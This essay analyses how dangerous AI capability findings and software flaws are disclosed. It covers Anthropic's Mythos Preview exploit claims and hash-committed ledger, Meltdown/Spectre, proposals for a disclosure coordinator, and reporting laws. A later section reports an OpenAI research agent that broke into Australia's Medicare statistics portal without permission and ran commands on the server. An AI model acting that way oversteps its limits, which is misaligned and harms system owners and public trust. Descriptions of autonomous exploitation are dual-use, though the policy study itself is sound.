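OpenSSL is a code library that encrypts connections for a large share of the internet's servers. On 25 October 2022, its developers announced that they would release version 3.0.7 a week later to fix a flaw they rated critical. They had used that rating, their highest, only once before. Many people feared another Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 that let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of servers using OpenSSL.

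Unlike Kaminsky, the OpenSSL team gave notice before a patch was available. It disclosed the flaw's severity and the affected versions, all from the 3.0 series. Most servers still ran an older series. Administrators could spend the week identifying which of their systems used version 3.0, without knowing the details of the flaw. Attackers learned only that there was a serious error somewhere in several hundred thousand lines of code, and nobody published the flaw before the patch came out.

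On 1 November the team disclosed two flaws and rated both high, one level below critical. The more serious one let an attacker write four bytes past the end of a block of memory while a program checked an email address in a certificate. The team had first thought this might let attackers run their own code on many machines. During the week, organisations with early access to the details tested it and found that common protections would stop such an attack on many systems, and that on some versions of Linux the four bytes landed where they did no harm.

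The early notice gave attackers little help, but it overstated the danger. Some administrators had cancelled other work for a flaw that few attackers could have used, and they may respond more slowly next time. The team could have waited for the tests before choosing a rating, but administrators would then have lost the week's warning. The team would have done better to say how far it had tested the rating. An AI developer faces the same problem when it announces a capability from early results, since the severity it first states may change once outsiders examine the model.

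### Project Zero's routine notices

Since 29 July 2025, Project Zero has routinely published four facts within about a week of reporting a flaw: the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the disclosure deadline expires. It calls this trial policy Reporting Transparency. The trial also covers flaws found by Google's Big Sleep agent, which found the curl flaw.

Tim Willis, who announced the trial for Project Zero, wanted to shorten what he calls the upstream patch gap, a delay that comes before the usual patch gap. A phone-chip maker may fix its code quickly, but phone makers must add the fix to their software before customers can install it. A phone maker that sees a notice about its chip supplier can ask the supplier about the coming fix. Researchers can also use the dates to measure how long a fix takes to reach people's devices.

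Willis expected the notices to draw attention to unrepaired flaws but not to help attackers, because they contain no technical details. Some vendors supply their products directly to users, so a notice brings them unwelcome attention without alerting anyone else who could help. He accepted this because such vendors accounted for a minority of Project Zero's reports. He also hoped people were no longer alarmed that software has flaws.

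Project Zero's list (2026) shows that the team reported a flaw in Apple's "macOS Frameworks" on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. An attacker learns almost nothing from this, since the frameworks contain a huge amount of code in which anyone would expect flaws. A notice about a small component narrows the search much more, especially now that an attacker can have an AI model read the whole component. Willis's argument is therefore strongest for large products.

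Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but thought that a notice without a severity rating could cause unnecessary panic. He also objected that Google gains when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader, Ian McKellar, replied that half the flaws then listed under the new policy were in Google's own products. This answers the charge of favouritism but not the worry about panic. OpenSSL had caused alarm by giving a severity rating that was too high, but omitting the rating, as Project Zero does, could also cause alarm.

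Project Zero's disclosure policy keeps the notices alongside the shorter deadlines of November 2026, which suggests that the team saw no serious harm from them. Their benefit is harder to judge, because the list gives the dates of reports and deadlines but not when phone makers and other downstream companies delivered the fix. The notices have a clear advantage over most others because each comes with a date on which Project Zero will publish the full report, so readers know when they will be able to check the claim.

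### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave early notice of both a dangerous capability and thousands of software flaws. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, limited access to the companies and open-source developers in Project Glasswing, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. They said they could not responsibly describe more than 99% of the flaws it had found, because those flaws were still unpatched.

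They therefore had to make their case with the remaining 1% and with tests on older flaws. They explained a few patched flaws in full, including a 27-year-old error that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD computer that answered ordinary internet connections. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and turned up several dozen other findings. With no human help after the first request, the model found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, and built an exploit that gave an attacker complete control of a server over the internet.

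Anthropic used old flaws to show the model's skill without exposing anyone to a new danger. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half. The two exploits described in detail used flaws that had been patched for over a year. In another test, the model tried to exploit known flaws in Firefox with some of the browser's usual defences missing. It produced 181 working exploits, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. However, a model may remember a published solution for an old flaw. Carlini and colleagues saw this in a few cases, but thought it unlikely to explain their main examples, because the model had written equally sophisticated exploits for new flaws.

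The post also described the search method. Anthropic put the model in an isolated computer with a program's code, gave it a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability, and let it experiment. To save effort, the model first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and began with the highest. Another copy of the model then checked each report. Anyone could try this with a public model. Developers often have good reason to withhold elicitation methods, but this one was simple, and Anthropic wanted defenders to use it too. It urged them to start searching with Opus 4.6 and other models they could already get.

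It is hard to tell whether the announcement helped attackers in other ways. The announcement confirmed that AI could build sophisticated exploits on its own, which might have encouraged rivals to develop the same ability. OpenAI didn't need the encouragement, since GPT-5.5 was ready for testing that same month, and Z.ai might have trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities anyway.

The secrecy also caused problems for defenders. Josh Gottheimer, a member of the US Congress, complained to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic then loosened the rules so that Glasswing participants could share their findings more widely. An early notice is less useful to defenders if the people who know the details are not allowed to answer their questions.

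### What a hash commitment proves

Anthropic published hash commitments for some of the flaws it could not describe. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, but changing a single letter produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, such as those in the SHA-3 family that Anthropic used, nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its fingerprint or to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

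Suppose that on 1 March a tester writes, "The model broke into the test network in 12 minutes," and adds a long random number. She publishes only the fingerprint of this text, say 7c41e09b. In June she publishes the text itself, and anyone can run it through the same function. If the result is 7c41e09b, she already had that exact text on 1 March and has not since changed 12 minutes to 2. (Real fingerprints are much longer, which makes a match by chance practically impossible.)

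The random number stops people from guessing the text. Without it, a reader could calculate the fingerprint for 1 minute, 2 minutes and so on until one matched. This is a serious risk for a bare test score, since a score out of 100 has only 101 possible values. A long technical report is too unpredictable to guess this way.

A hash commitment proves that somebody had a particular document by a particular date, but not that the document is true, that the person who committed to it wrote it, or even that it concerns a software flaw. Carlini and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the files "could be empty". An empty file always has the same SHA-3 hash, and none of Anthropic's published hashes matches it, but the hash of a file full of nonsense would look no different from the hash of a real report.

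A developer could also cheat with genuine documents by committing to one report that its model is dangerous and another that it is safe, then opening whichever turned out to be convenient. Readers can guard against this only if they know how many commitments the developer has made and expect it to open them all. Hash commitments therefore give readers little reason to believe a claim on the day it appears. They make it harder for the developer to change the evidence later, which matters only if the developer eventually publishes the documents.

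### The fifteen April commitments

Anthropic published fifteen hashes on 7 April, seven for written reports and eight for proofs of concept. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the document no later than 135 days (90 plus 45) after reporting the flaw to the vendor. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August. Anthropic's main announcement said only that the company would reveal the specifics after a fix was in place. If a vendor never fixes a flaw, only the promise with a deadline would oblige Anthropic to publish the details.

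On 17 July the post still showed all fifteen hashes and none of the documents. Anthropic was not necessarily late, since it may have reported the flaws in April or afterwards. Documents published later are harder to trace to the April hashes because Anthropic now records its findings in a public ledger that uses a longer type of SHA-3 hash. The ledger's hashes cannot match the April ones, even for the same flaw.

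Several flaws that have since become public resemble those Anthropic described in April. The table compares the April descriptions with the CVE records on the ledger in November.

| What Anthropic described in April | Hashes | Possible matches |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on web browsers | 2 | No obvious match |
| A flaw in a virtual machine monitor | 1 | Firecracker, CVE-2026-5747 |
| A way to gain full control of FreeBSD from an ordinary account | 2 | FreeBSD, CVE-2026-5398 |
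| Ways to gain full control of Linux from an ordinary account | 4 | Linux, CVE-2026-31554 and CVE-2026-43074 |
| A way past a phone's lock screen | 1 | No obvious match |
| A way to crash an operating system remotely | 1 | No obvious match |
| Flaws in cryptography libraries | 3 | Botan, CVE-2026-34580, and wolfSSL, CVE-2026-5194 |
| A Linux flaw that reveals where the system keeps its code in memory | 1 | No obvious match |

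These matches rest only on similar descriptions. One of the closest involves Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor, which lets several customers share a computer while keeping them apart. Anthropic said it had found a virtual machine monitor in which a customer's program could write into the host's memory. NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes such a flaw in Firecracker and is dated the same day as Anthropic's announcement. Neither the NVD entry nor the ledger connects this flaw to the April hash.

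Even if a reader were certain that a CVE record matched a ledger entry, they could not verify the commitment without running the exact document behind it through the hash function. A vendor's advisory about the same flaw is a different document, so it would produce a different hash. Outsiders therefore cannot use the ledger and the CVE records to confirm that Anthropic kept any of its fifteen promises.

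### The public ledger

Anthropic launched the ledger on 22 May, together with a dashboard of totals. For each finding, the ledger at first shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity ratings once it has sent the report to the software's maintainers, and reveals the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the committed document also includes the location of the flaw, the steps for reproducing it and a fingerprint of the proof of concept. A reader can download the document, calculate its hash and compare that with the hash in the ledger.

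The ledger improves on the April list because Anthropic does not delete hashes, even when it withdraws a finding. It adds a note instead, so outsiders can see how many claims it has abandoned. Anthropic also corrects its totals openly. Three totals fell between October and November because it discovered that many reported findings were duplicates.

On 2 November 2026, the ledger had 7,349 entries, according to Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and the maintainers had patched 629, or about one in eight. As of May, they had patched 97 of 1,596, or about one in sixteen. Checking is slow, and Anthropic says it and the firms have confirmed many other flaws that they have not had the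 capacity to report.

A ledger entry can disclose a flaw while the document behind its hash remains unpublished, as happened with wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections. The flaw let an attacker forge a certificate for any website. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* gives a detailed report and says that the maintainers received it on 26 March and released a patch on 8 April. Anthropic still withholds the hashed document because it mentions other findings that are not yet public, so readers cannot check whether the published report is what Anthropic committed to. Hashing a separate document for each finding would have avoided this problem.

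That commitment also cannot show that Anthropic knew of the flaw before the wolfSSL patch. The entry is dated 26 March, but Anthropic takes these dates from its own records, and they can be earlier than the day the hash was calculated or published. A hash proves possession only from the moment outsiders can see it, and the ledger was not public until May, more than six weeks after the patch.

### Late openings and disputed totals

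VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, provided the most detailed outside scrutiny. On 15 April it found 40 CVE records that credited Anthropic's researchers or their partners, including 28 for Firefox, but only one that anybody had explicitly tied to Project Glasswing. This low number was unsurprising a week after the announcement because nearly all the flaws were unpatched.

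Garrity made a more serious complaint on 9 June in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. Ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline and were still hidden, and another 168 would reach it within 30 days. Anthropic had not updated the ledger since its launch, and the FreeBSD flaw that it had made famous in April was missing. Garrity also found the policy confusing. In one passage, Anthropic promised details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever came first, but in another it said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch.

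The next update came in late August, so the ten findings stayed hidden on the ledger for about eleven more weeks. Even if Anthropic had been entitled to another 45 days for each finding, that time would have run out by 24 July. The policy allows exceptions, and some details may have appeared in vendors' advisories. But a reader relying on the ledger would have seen the deadlines pass without explanation, and in those months the ledger was a poor substitute for a firm publication date.

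Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 repaired findings on the ledger after the August update, while the dashboard showed 421. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the ledger listed as repaired. The dates given for findings becoming public did not match the days they appeared on the ledger. Eighteen of the revealed flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them. By November the ledger included the FreeBSD flaw, and the withdrawals are partly a sign that Anthropic was correcting its records. Still, the mismatched totals made it hard for outsiders to use the ledger to check Anthropic's claims.

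The severity ratings also cast doubt on the April claim of thousands of high and critical flaws, which is probably too high by the maintainers' standards. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. The outside firms agreed much more closely with Claude, giving the same rating in 88% of the cases on the November dashboard. Anthropic attributes the maintainers' lower ratings to rules specific to their projects. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl*, for instance, records an encryption flaw that Claude and the outside firm rated high and the maintainers rated medium. Maintainers know better how people use their software, though they may also be inclined to play down its flaws.

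Their experience with the reports varied. Of the five findings Stenberg received for curl, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. wolfSSL published an article on how the model had helped harden its code. The team says it repairs flaws in 36 hours on average, which few volunteer projects could match.

### What sceptics could test

Others doubted the capability itself. On 8 June, the security consultant Davi Ottenheimer (2026) advised company boards in *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing* not to pay extra for the model or rely on it. He complained that Anthropic had published no steps for reproducing its results and that companies with a financial interest in Anthropic were vouching for the model. His complaint about missing evidence was fair, but his comparison of 23,019 findings with only 75 repairs was misleading, because most of the findings were candidates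 that no maintainer had yet received.

Ottenheimer's best argument concerned the flaws that Anthropic had described in full. The FreeBSD flaw was in code from the University of Michigan. MIT had patched that code in 2007, but FreeBSD imported the unpatched version a year later and never applied the fix. He therefore suspected that the model had recognised an old flaw from its training data. The security company AISLE found that all eight of the freely downloadable models it tested could detect the FreeBSD flaw, one of them for $0.11 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which companies price AI use). Niels Provos, who had written the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, also used cheaper models to reproduce the discovery of that flaw.

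These tests show that cheaper models could detect some of the showcase flaws, but the testers already knew what to look for. Detection is also only part of what Anthropic had claimed, and its main concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks without help. Some of the sceptics' claims proved wrong too. Ottenheimer had questioned whether Mythos Preview had found the FreeBSD flaw at all, and revised flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026) after Carlini wrote to confirm that the model had found it.

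Better evidence came on 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, when *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on two new academic tests that used only patched flaws. One of them, ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Bugcrowd, contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The model gets the vulnerable program and the patch and must build an attack. Scoring is automatic and based on how far the model gets. Mythos Preview gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so with the same tools, though one succeeded twice with its developer's own tools.

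ExploitGym, led by the University of California, Berkeley, and several other universities, covers 898 flaws in a wider range of software. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's total rose to 226 when Cheng and colleagues also counted attacks that used a different flaw.

Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself, which is a weakness, but it gave the ExploitBench researchers every transcript, and they verified the results. AISI's own tests that April supported the same conclusion. Together, these results support the announcement's central claim much better than the hashes do. They are also evidence against much of Ottenheimer's argument about cheap models, because they measure how well models build exploits, and the models differed greatly in that ability.

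Later releases let more people judge for themselves, within limits. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, which Quartz (2026) describes as its first general release of a Mythos-class model, with filters that block high-risk cyber requests. Sceptics could therefore use the model but could not freely test the disputed ability. Cheng and colleagues had predicted in May that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months. Less than three months later, GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, came close to that level.

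Anthropic could have provided much of this evidence sooner. Its researchers thought existing public tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, and the two harder ones appeared only after the announcement. But the researchers already had hundreds of patched flaws they could use to compare models, and could have asked an outside group to run or check those comparisons before 7 April. Readers would then have had independent evidence of the capability on the first day, without learning anything about the unpatched flaws.

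## Who should hold the evidence in the meantime

An outside check matters more for a dangerous capability than for a software flaw, because the AI developer is often both the finder and the vendor. The developer then decides whether the result is real, how serious it is, who should hear about it and when to publish, and has a commercial interest in each decision.

Outside testers only partly correct this. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that these developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, and that the developers alone decide when to update their safeguards.

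### What a coordinator would do

A coordinator for capability findings would have five tasks:

1. It receives the evidence soon after the developer finds it, through a channel that somebody watches.
2. It verifies the finding, which requires specialists and enough access to the model to repeat the tests.
3. It warns the people who can strengthen defences, and decides who they are.
4. It keeps a dated record that the developer cannot alter.
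5. It enforces the date on which the developer promised to publish or to justify further delay.

In two earlier cases, one of these was missing. The CDC had the specialists to test botulinum toxin type H but waited more than two years for the bacterium. When findings on Anthropic's ledger passed their deadlines in 2026, an outside company noticed, but it had no copies of the documents and could only complain.

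The fifth task makes the first harder, because a developer will hesitate to give evidence to a coordinator that might publish it against the developer's wishes. The developer and the coordinator would therefore need to agree on terms before any finding exists, including what the coordinator may release and when. At a minimum, the coordinator should be free to announce that a deadline has passed.

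### Meltdown and Spectre

The third task, choosing whom to warn, caused the most trouble in the disclosure of Meltdown and Spectre, two families of flaws in computer processors. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them in advance. Wrong predictions leave traces in the processor's fast memory, and an attacker can use these traces to infer data they should not be able to read. On a cloud computer shared by several customers, one customer could read another's passwords or encryption keys.

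According to ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*, Google's researchers told Intel about the flaws in June 2017, which started a 90-day notice period. That period would have ended by late September, but the companies involved kept the flaws secret for much longer because both processors and operating systems needed changes. They planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, but hints had been appearing in public since November, and the news came out on 3 January.

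Art Manion told the US Senate on behalf of CERT/CC that disclosure between one finder and one vendor was largely a solved problem, but that disclosure among many vendors was still unsolved (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). He described up to three rounds of private warnings. The first goes to the companies that can repair the flaw at its source, in this case the processor makers Intel, AMD and Arm. The second goes to companies that build on their products, such as Microsoft and Apple. The third, which is rarely necessary, goes to large service providers and the people who protect critical infrastructure.

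The companies managed the first two rounds fairly well but told few people in the third. Senator John Thune, who chaired the hearing, said that only IBM reported contacting the US government before the flaws became public, and that no vendor had asked CERT/CC for help, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*. Intel had meanwhile told some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, Digital Trends reported. Senators objected that foreign companies had heard before the US government, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018).

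Intel said it had followed the accepted guidelines and saw no need to tell the authorities because nobody had exploited the flaws. It also said it had intended to brief the government before 9 January but could not because the news broke early. A warning left until the last week can come too late if the news leaks. Microsoft already had a programme that gave governments five days' notice of flaws, but a leak six days early would have come before that notice too.

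Because of the surprise, many organisations spent the first days of January trying to understand the flaws, and some hurried repairs did damage. Intel's first updates made computers unstable, some Microsoft updates stopped computers with AMD processors from starting, and an early repair for Windows 7 mistakenly let any user take complete control of the machine. Manion attributed these problems partly to the short notice and partly to the difficulty of the repair. In a letter to CERT/CC that July, Thune and Greg Walden, who chaired the corresponding House committee, wrote that companies need timely notice if they must test patches extensively before installing them (Senate Commerce Committee, *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, 2018).

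Manion still judged the process reasonably successful, because rival companies had cooperated and updates protected many users at once. But he thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing a leak. CERT/CC normally tells more people, and in thirty years and tens of thousands of cases he knew of only a few leaks by organisations it had told. CERT/CC had an interest in arguing that vendors should have contacted it. His count also covers only known leaks, and CERT/CC might never learn that a recipient had quietly passed a flaw to an intelligence agency.

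The lesson for capability findings is to choose recipients by what they can do with the warning. Intel's customers could protect large numbers of users, which was a good reason to tell them whatever their nationality. The same reasoning applied to government agencies that would have to advise hospitals and power companies on the day the flaws became public.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

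Joe O'Brien and others proposed the fullest plan for an AI coordinator, Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, in June 2024 after interviewing 66 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. People can use a dual-use capability for harm or for protection. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) summarised the plan for US policymakers.

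The plan has three roles. Finders, who may be developers, hired testers, government evaluators or independent researchers, discover capabilities. A coordinator, ideally a government office, receives their reports and sorts them by urgency. Defenders are the agencies and companies that can act, organised into working groups for particular dangers. For example, the health department would lead the group on biological weapons, and CISA the group on cyberattacks. Developers would have to report test results and safeguards, but not the model's architecture, training data or training techniques, which a thief could use to build a competing system.

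The designers budgeted $8 million a year for the coordinator, mostly for fifteen staff, and expected 100 to 1,000 reports. At the upper end, each employee would handle more than one report a week. At that rate, staff could sort and forward reports but not repeat difficult tests, so the plan relies on other agencies to verify them.

The warning is useful only if, until defences are ready, hostile people either do not know that the capability is available or cannot get a model that has it. Where the danger is that the developer loses control of the model, the developer's security must also be good enough to contain it.

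A worked example shows how the plan would deal with a cyber capability:

1. Partway through training a model, a developer finds that it can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself.
2. The developer reports this directly to the government coordinator.
3. The coordinator passes the report to CISA.
4. CISA repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council. The developer meanwhile tightens its security and restricts the model.
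5. Federal agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws in several infrastructure sectors so that their owners can repair them. The government also imposes security requirements on AI developers to prevent theft.
6. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

Project Glasswing later carried out a private version of the fifth step. The sixth step now looks optimistic, because Z.ai's freely available GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in under five months. Defenders in the example would have had less than half the time they needed.

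Secrecy about the capability's existence is also a benefit under the plan, but an early public notice gives up some of it. The conflict is smaller than it appears because the second condition, access to a suitable model, usually matters more. In the worked example, nobody sets a date for telling the public anything.

Outsiders have more power in another of the plan's examples. Academic researchers discover before release that a biological design tool can help create dangerous viruses. If the developer fails to report this, the researchers can tell the coordinator themselves through a whistleblower channel, so the developer doesn't control whether anyone hears about the finding.

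### Assumptions that have lapsed

The plan assumed that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security was already receiving mandatory reports about powerful models under President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might end this requirement, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, which the plan wanted Congress to fund for testing, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The plan assigned deception and manipulation to the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the State Department's Global Engagement Center, both of which have closed.

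These changes removed the plan's legal basis, but two years later Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, still saw a need for a standing body. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), she proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where companies and intelligence agencies would exchange classified information, starting with biological dangers. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 had given agencies 120 days to build partnerships with AI companies, but she thought it focused too much on cyber threats and left the partnerships improvised.

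### Who gets to use the model early

In the worked example, defenders needed the dangerous model itself to find the flaws they had to repair. Who gets early access to a model can therefore matter as much as who sees its test results. "Responsible Advanced Access", a proposal from the Aspen Institute's Aspen Digital programme, accepts that only some organisations should get a model with advanced cyber abilities early, but objects to developers choosing them in private.

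They name three dangers. A developer does not know every kind of equipment that power companies, banks and telephone networks use, so it may leave whole sectors unprotected. Organisations it passes over cannot tell whether it chose by risk or by personal connections, and their competitors gain an advantage. Finally, a model may reveal flaws faster than uncoordinated defenders can repair them.

The proposal would make the rules public while keeping technical details secret. The rules would cover who qualifies, what recipients must do in return, the order in which access widens, who brings the parties together, and who enforces the terms. Organisations would qualify based on how much damage their failure would cause, or because their technology would help find important flaws. Existing advisory and coordinating bodies would run the process, without new licences.

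All four authors work for Comcast, a US cable and internet company that could expect to qualify under their proposal. Their point about gaps in coverage is still good, because a developer's customers and contacts are a poor guide to which organisations most need protection. Public criteria would also have made it easier to judge the selection of companies for Project Glasswing. The proposal does not settle how to rank a telephone network against a hospital, and it would help less in biology, where defenders need treatments and screening more than wider access to the model.

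### Who could do the job in late 2026

No existing body performs all five tasks, but several can do some of them. Government testing institutes such as CAISI and AISI are the strongest candidates for verification because they can examine a model before the public sees it. The US government and AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). But the institutes depend largely on developers' cooperation, which they would risk by publishing evidence without permission. Hersman adds that CAISI's voluntary, unclassified work cannot replace a channel for secret intelligence.

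The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has more legal power. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. But its authority mainly covers models offered in the EU, so it is a weaker candidate to hold evidence about a model that a California developer has decided not to release.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could learn of a finding sooner than any of these. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with them and wants legislation to require them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for similar steps across the industry. An evaluator who sees results as they arrive does not have to wait for the company to decide they are worth reporting. This protects the public only if the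 evaluator is allowed to tell someone outside the company without its consent.

A company can also publish a redacted document and give an outside reviewer the full version. Anthropic did this with its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received the unredacted report and judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. For a later review of the risks from automated AI research, METR used a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of the text with five passages that the public could not read. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on private evidence.

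Readers learn from such a review that someone independent has seen the hidden text and whether there was a good reason to hide it. The review cannot show that the company put everything relevant into the full version, but an embedded evaluator could check that, so the two arrangements work better together.

The best arrangement would probably divide the work. Embedded evaluators would confirm on the first day that the evidence exists. A government institute would repeat the tests and warn defenders, because it has specialists and secure facilities. A separate organisation would keep the record and announce missed dates, since a government using the information for defence may prefer to keep it secret for longer. CERT/CC has the most relevant experience for this last role, but it is not completely independent, because it belongs to a research centre that the US Defense Department sponsors.

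### What the law requires

New laws require some reporting, mostly of incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | What the developer must report | Time limit | Does it cover a capability found before release? |
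|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Partly, through regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents, to a new state office | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | Not as an incident in itself |
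| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, to the AI Office and national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | In the safety report due when the model goes on the EU market |

A capability finding usually falls outside California's definition of an incident. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model or loss of control over it. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. When a model plans the production of a dangerous pathogen during a laboratory evaluation, none of these has happened yet.

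The summaries of internal risk come closer. Large developers must send them to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. But the summaries concern danger from the company's own use of its models. Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model could help make a weapon, stores the model securely and never uses it. The developer may have no duty under any of the three to report what it found, although other developers may be a few months from building a model with the same capability.

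California's law does help with later publication. If a developer deletes sensitive passages from a safety document it must publish, it has to explain the deletions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. The law also protects some employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. Few had such protection when O'Brien and others made their proposal.

### An AI agent in the Medicare portal

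In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The case shows how long a warning can take to arrive when a developer has to decide for itself whom to tell. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament.

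OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get private data from one government institute and then turned to the Medicare site, which belongs to the agency Services Australia. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and it read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

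| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach after reviewing old test and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email during a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
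| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have heard | 92 |

According to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), by 24 September the government had made the breach public and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had criticised OpenAI's response. Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), admitting that its models had entered Australian government websites without permission and that it should have responded better.

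OpenAI had treated the matter as an ordinary software flaw. It wrote to Services Australia's address for public reports, described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing. That would have been a normal first step if a researcher had merely noticed a weakness in the site. But an AI agent had already used the weakness to break in, and a government needs to hear that from someone who will keep calling until an official answers.

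A coordinator could have cut much of the 38-day delay after day 54, but not the first 54 days, because OpenAI apparently had not yet noticed the breach. A duty to report within 72 hours would have removed nearly four weeks, and a coordinator with an emergency contact in each country could have reached senior officials the same day. It could also have agreed a date for the announcement. The documents show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

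The laws in the table would have done little for Australia even if all of them had been in force, because each directs reports to authorities in its own jurisdiction. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Similar contacts among friendly governments should be easier to arrange.

### Fear of what governments will do

Some people object to telling governments because governments attack computers as well as defend them. The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for intelligence work. After the Senate hearing on Meltdown and Spectre, OODA Loop's *China probably knew about Spectre and Meltdown bugs before the U.S* (2018) reported that Chinese companies had probably passed Intel's warning on to their government. This was an inference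 from the companies' relationship with the state, and nobody showed that China had used the flaws. The concern was still reasonable. Jake Williams, who had worked for the US National Security Agency, said that any intelligence organisation would have been very interested in the flaws.

The objection is strongest for material that a government could use immediately, such as forty working exploits. Those can go directly to the vendors without passing through a government. A test score gives an intelligence agency much less, because the agency still needs a model with the capability. The agency may then demand access to that model, which the developer or a court can resist more easily if the coordinator has no intelligence role. Hersman wants her centre to stay out of foreign intelligence collection, but other countries would find that hard to believe because she would also bring in the National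 Security Agency and the CIA.

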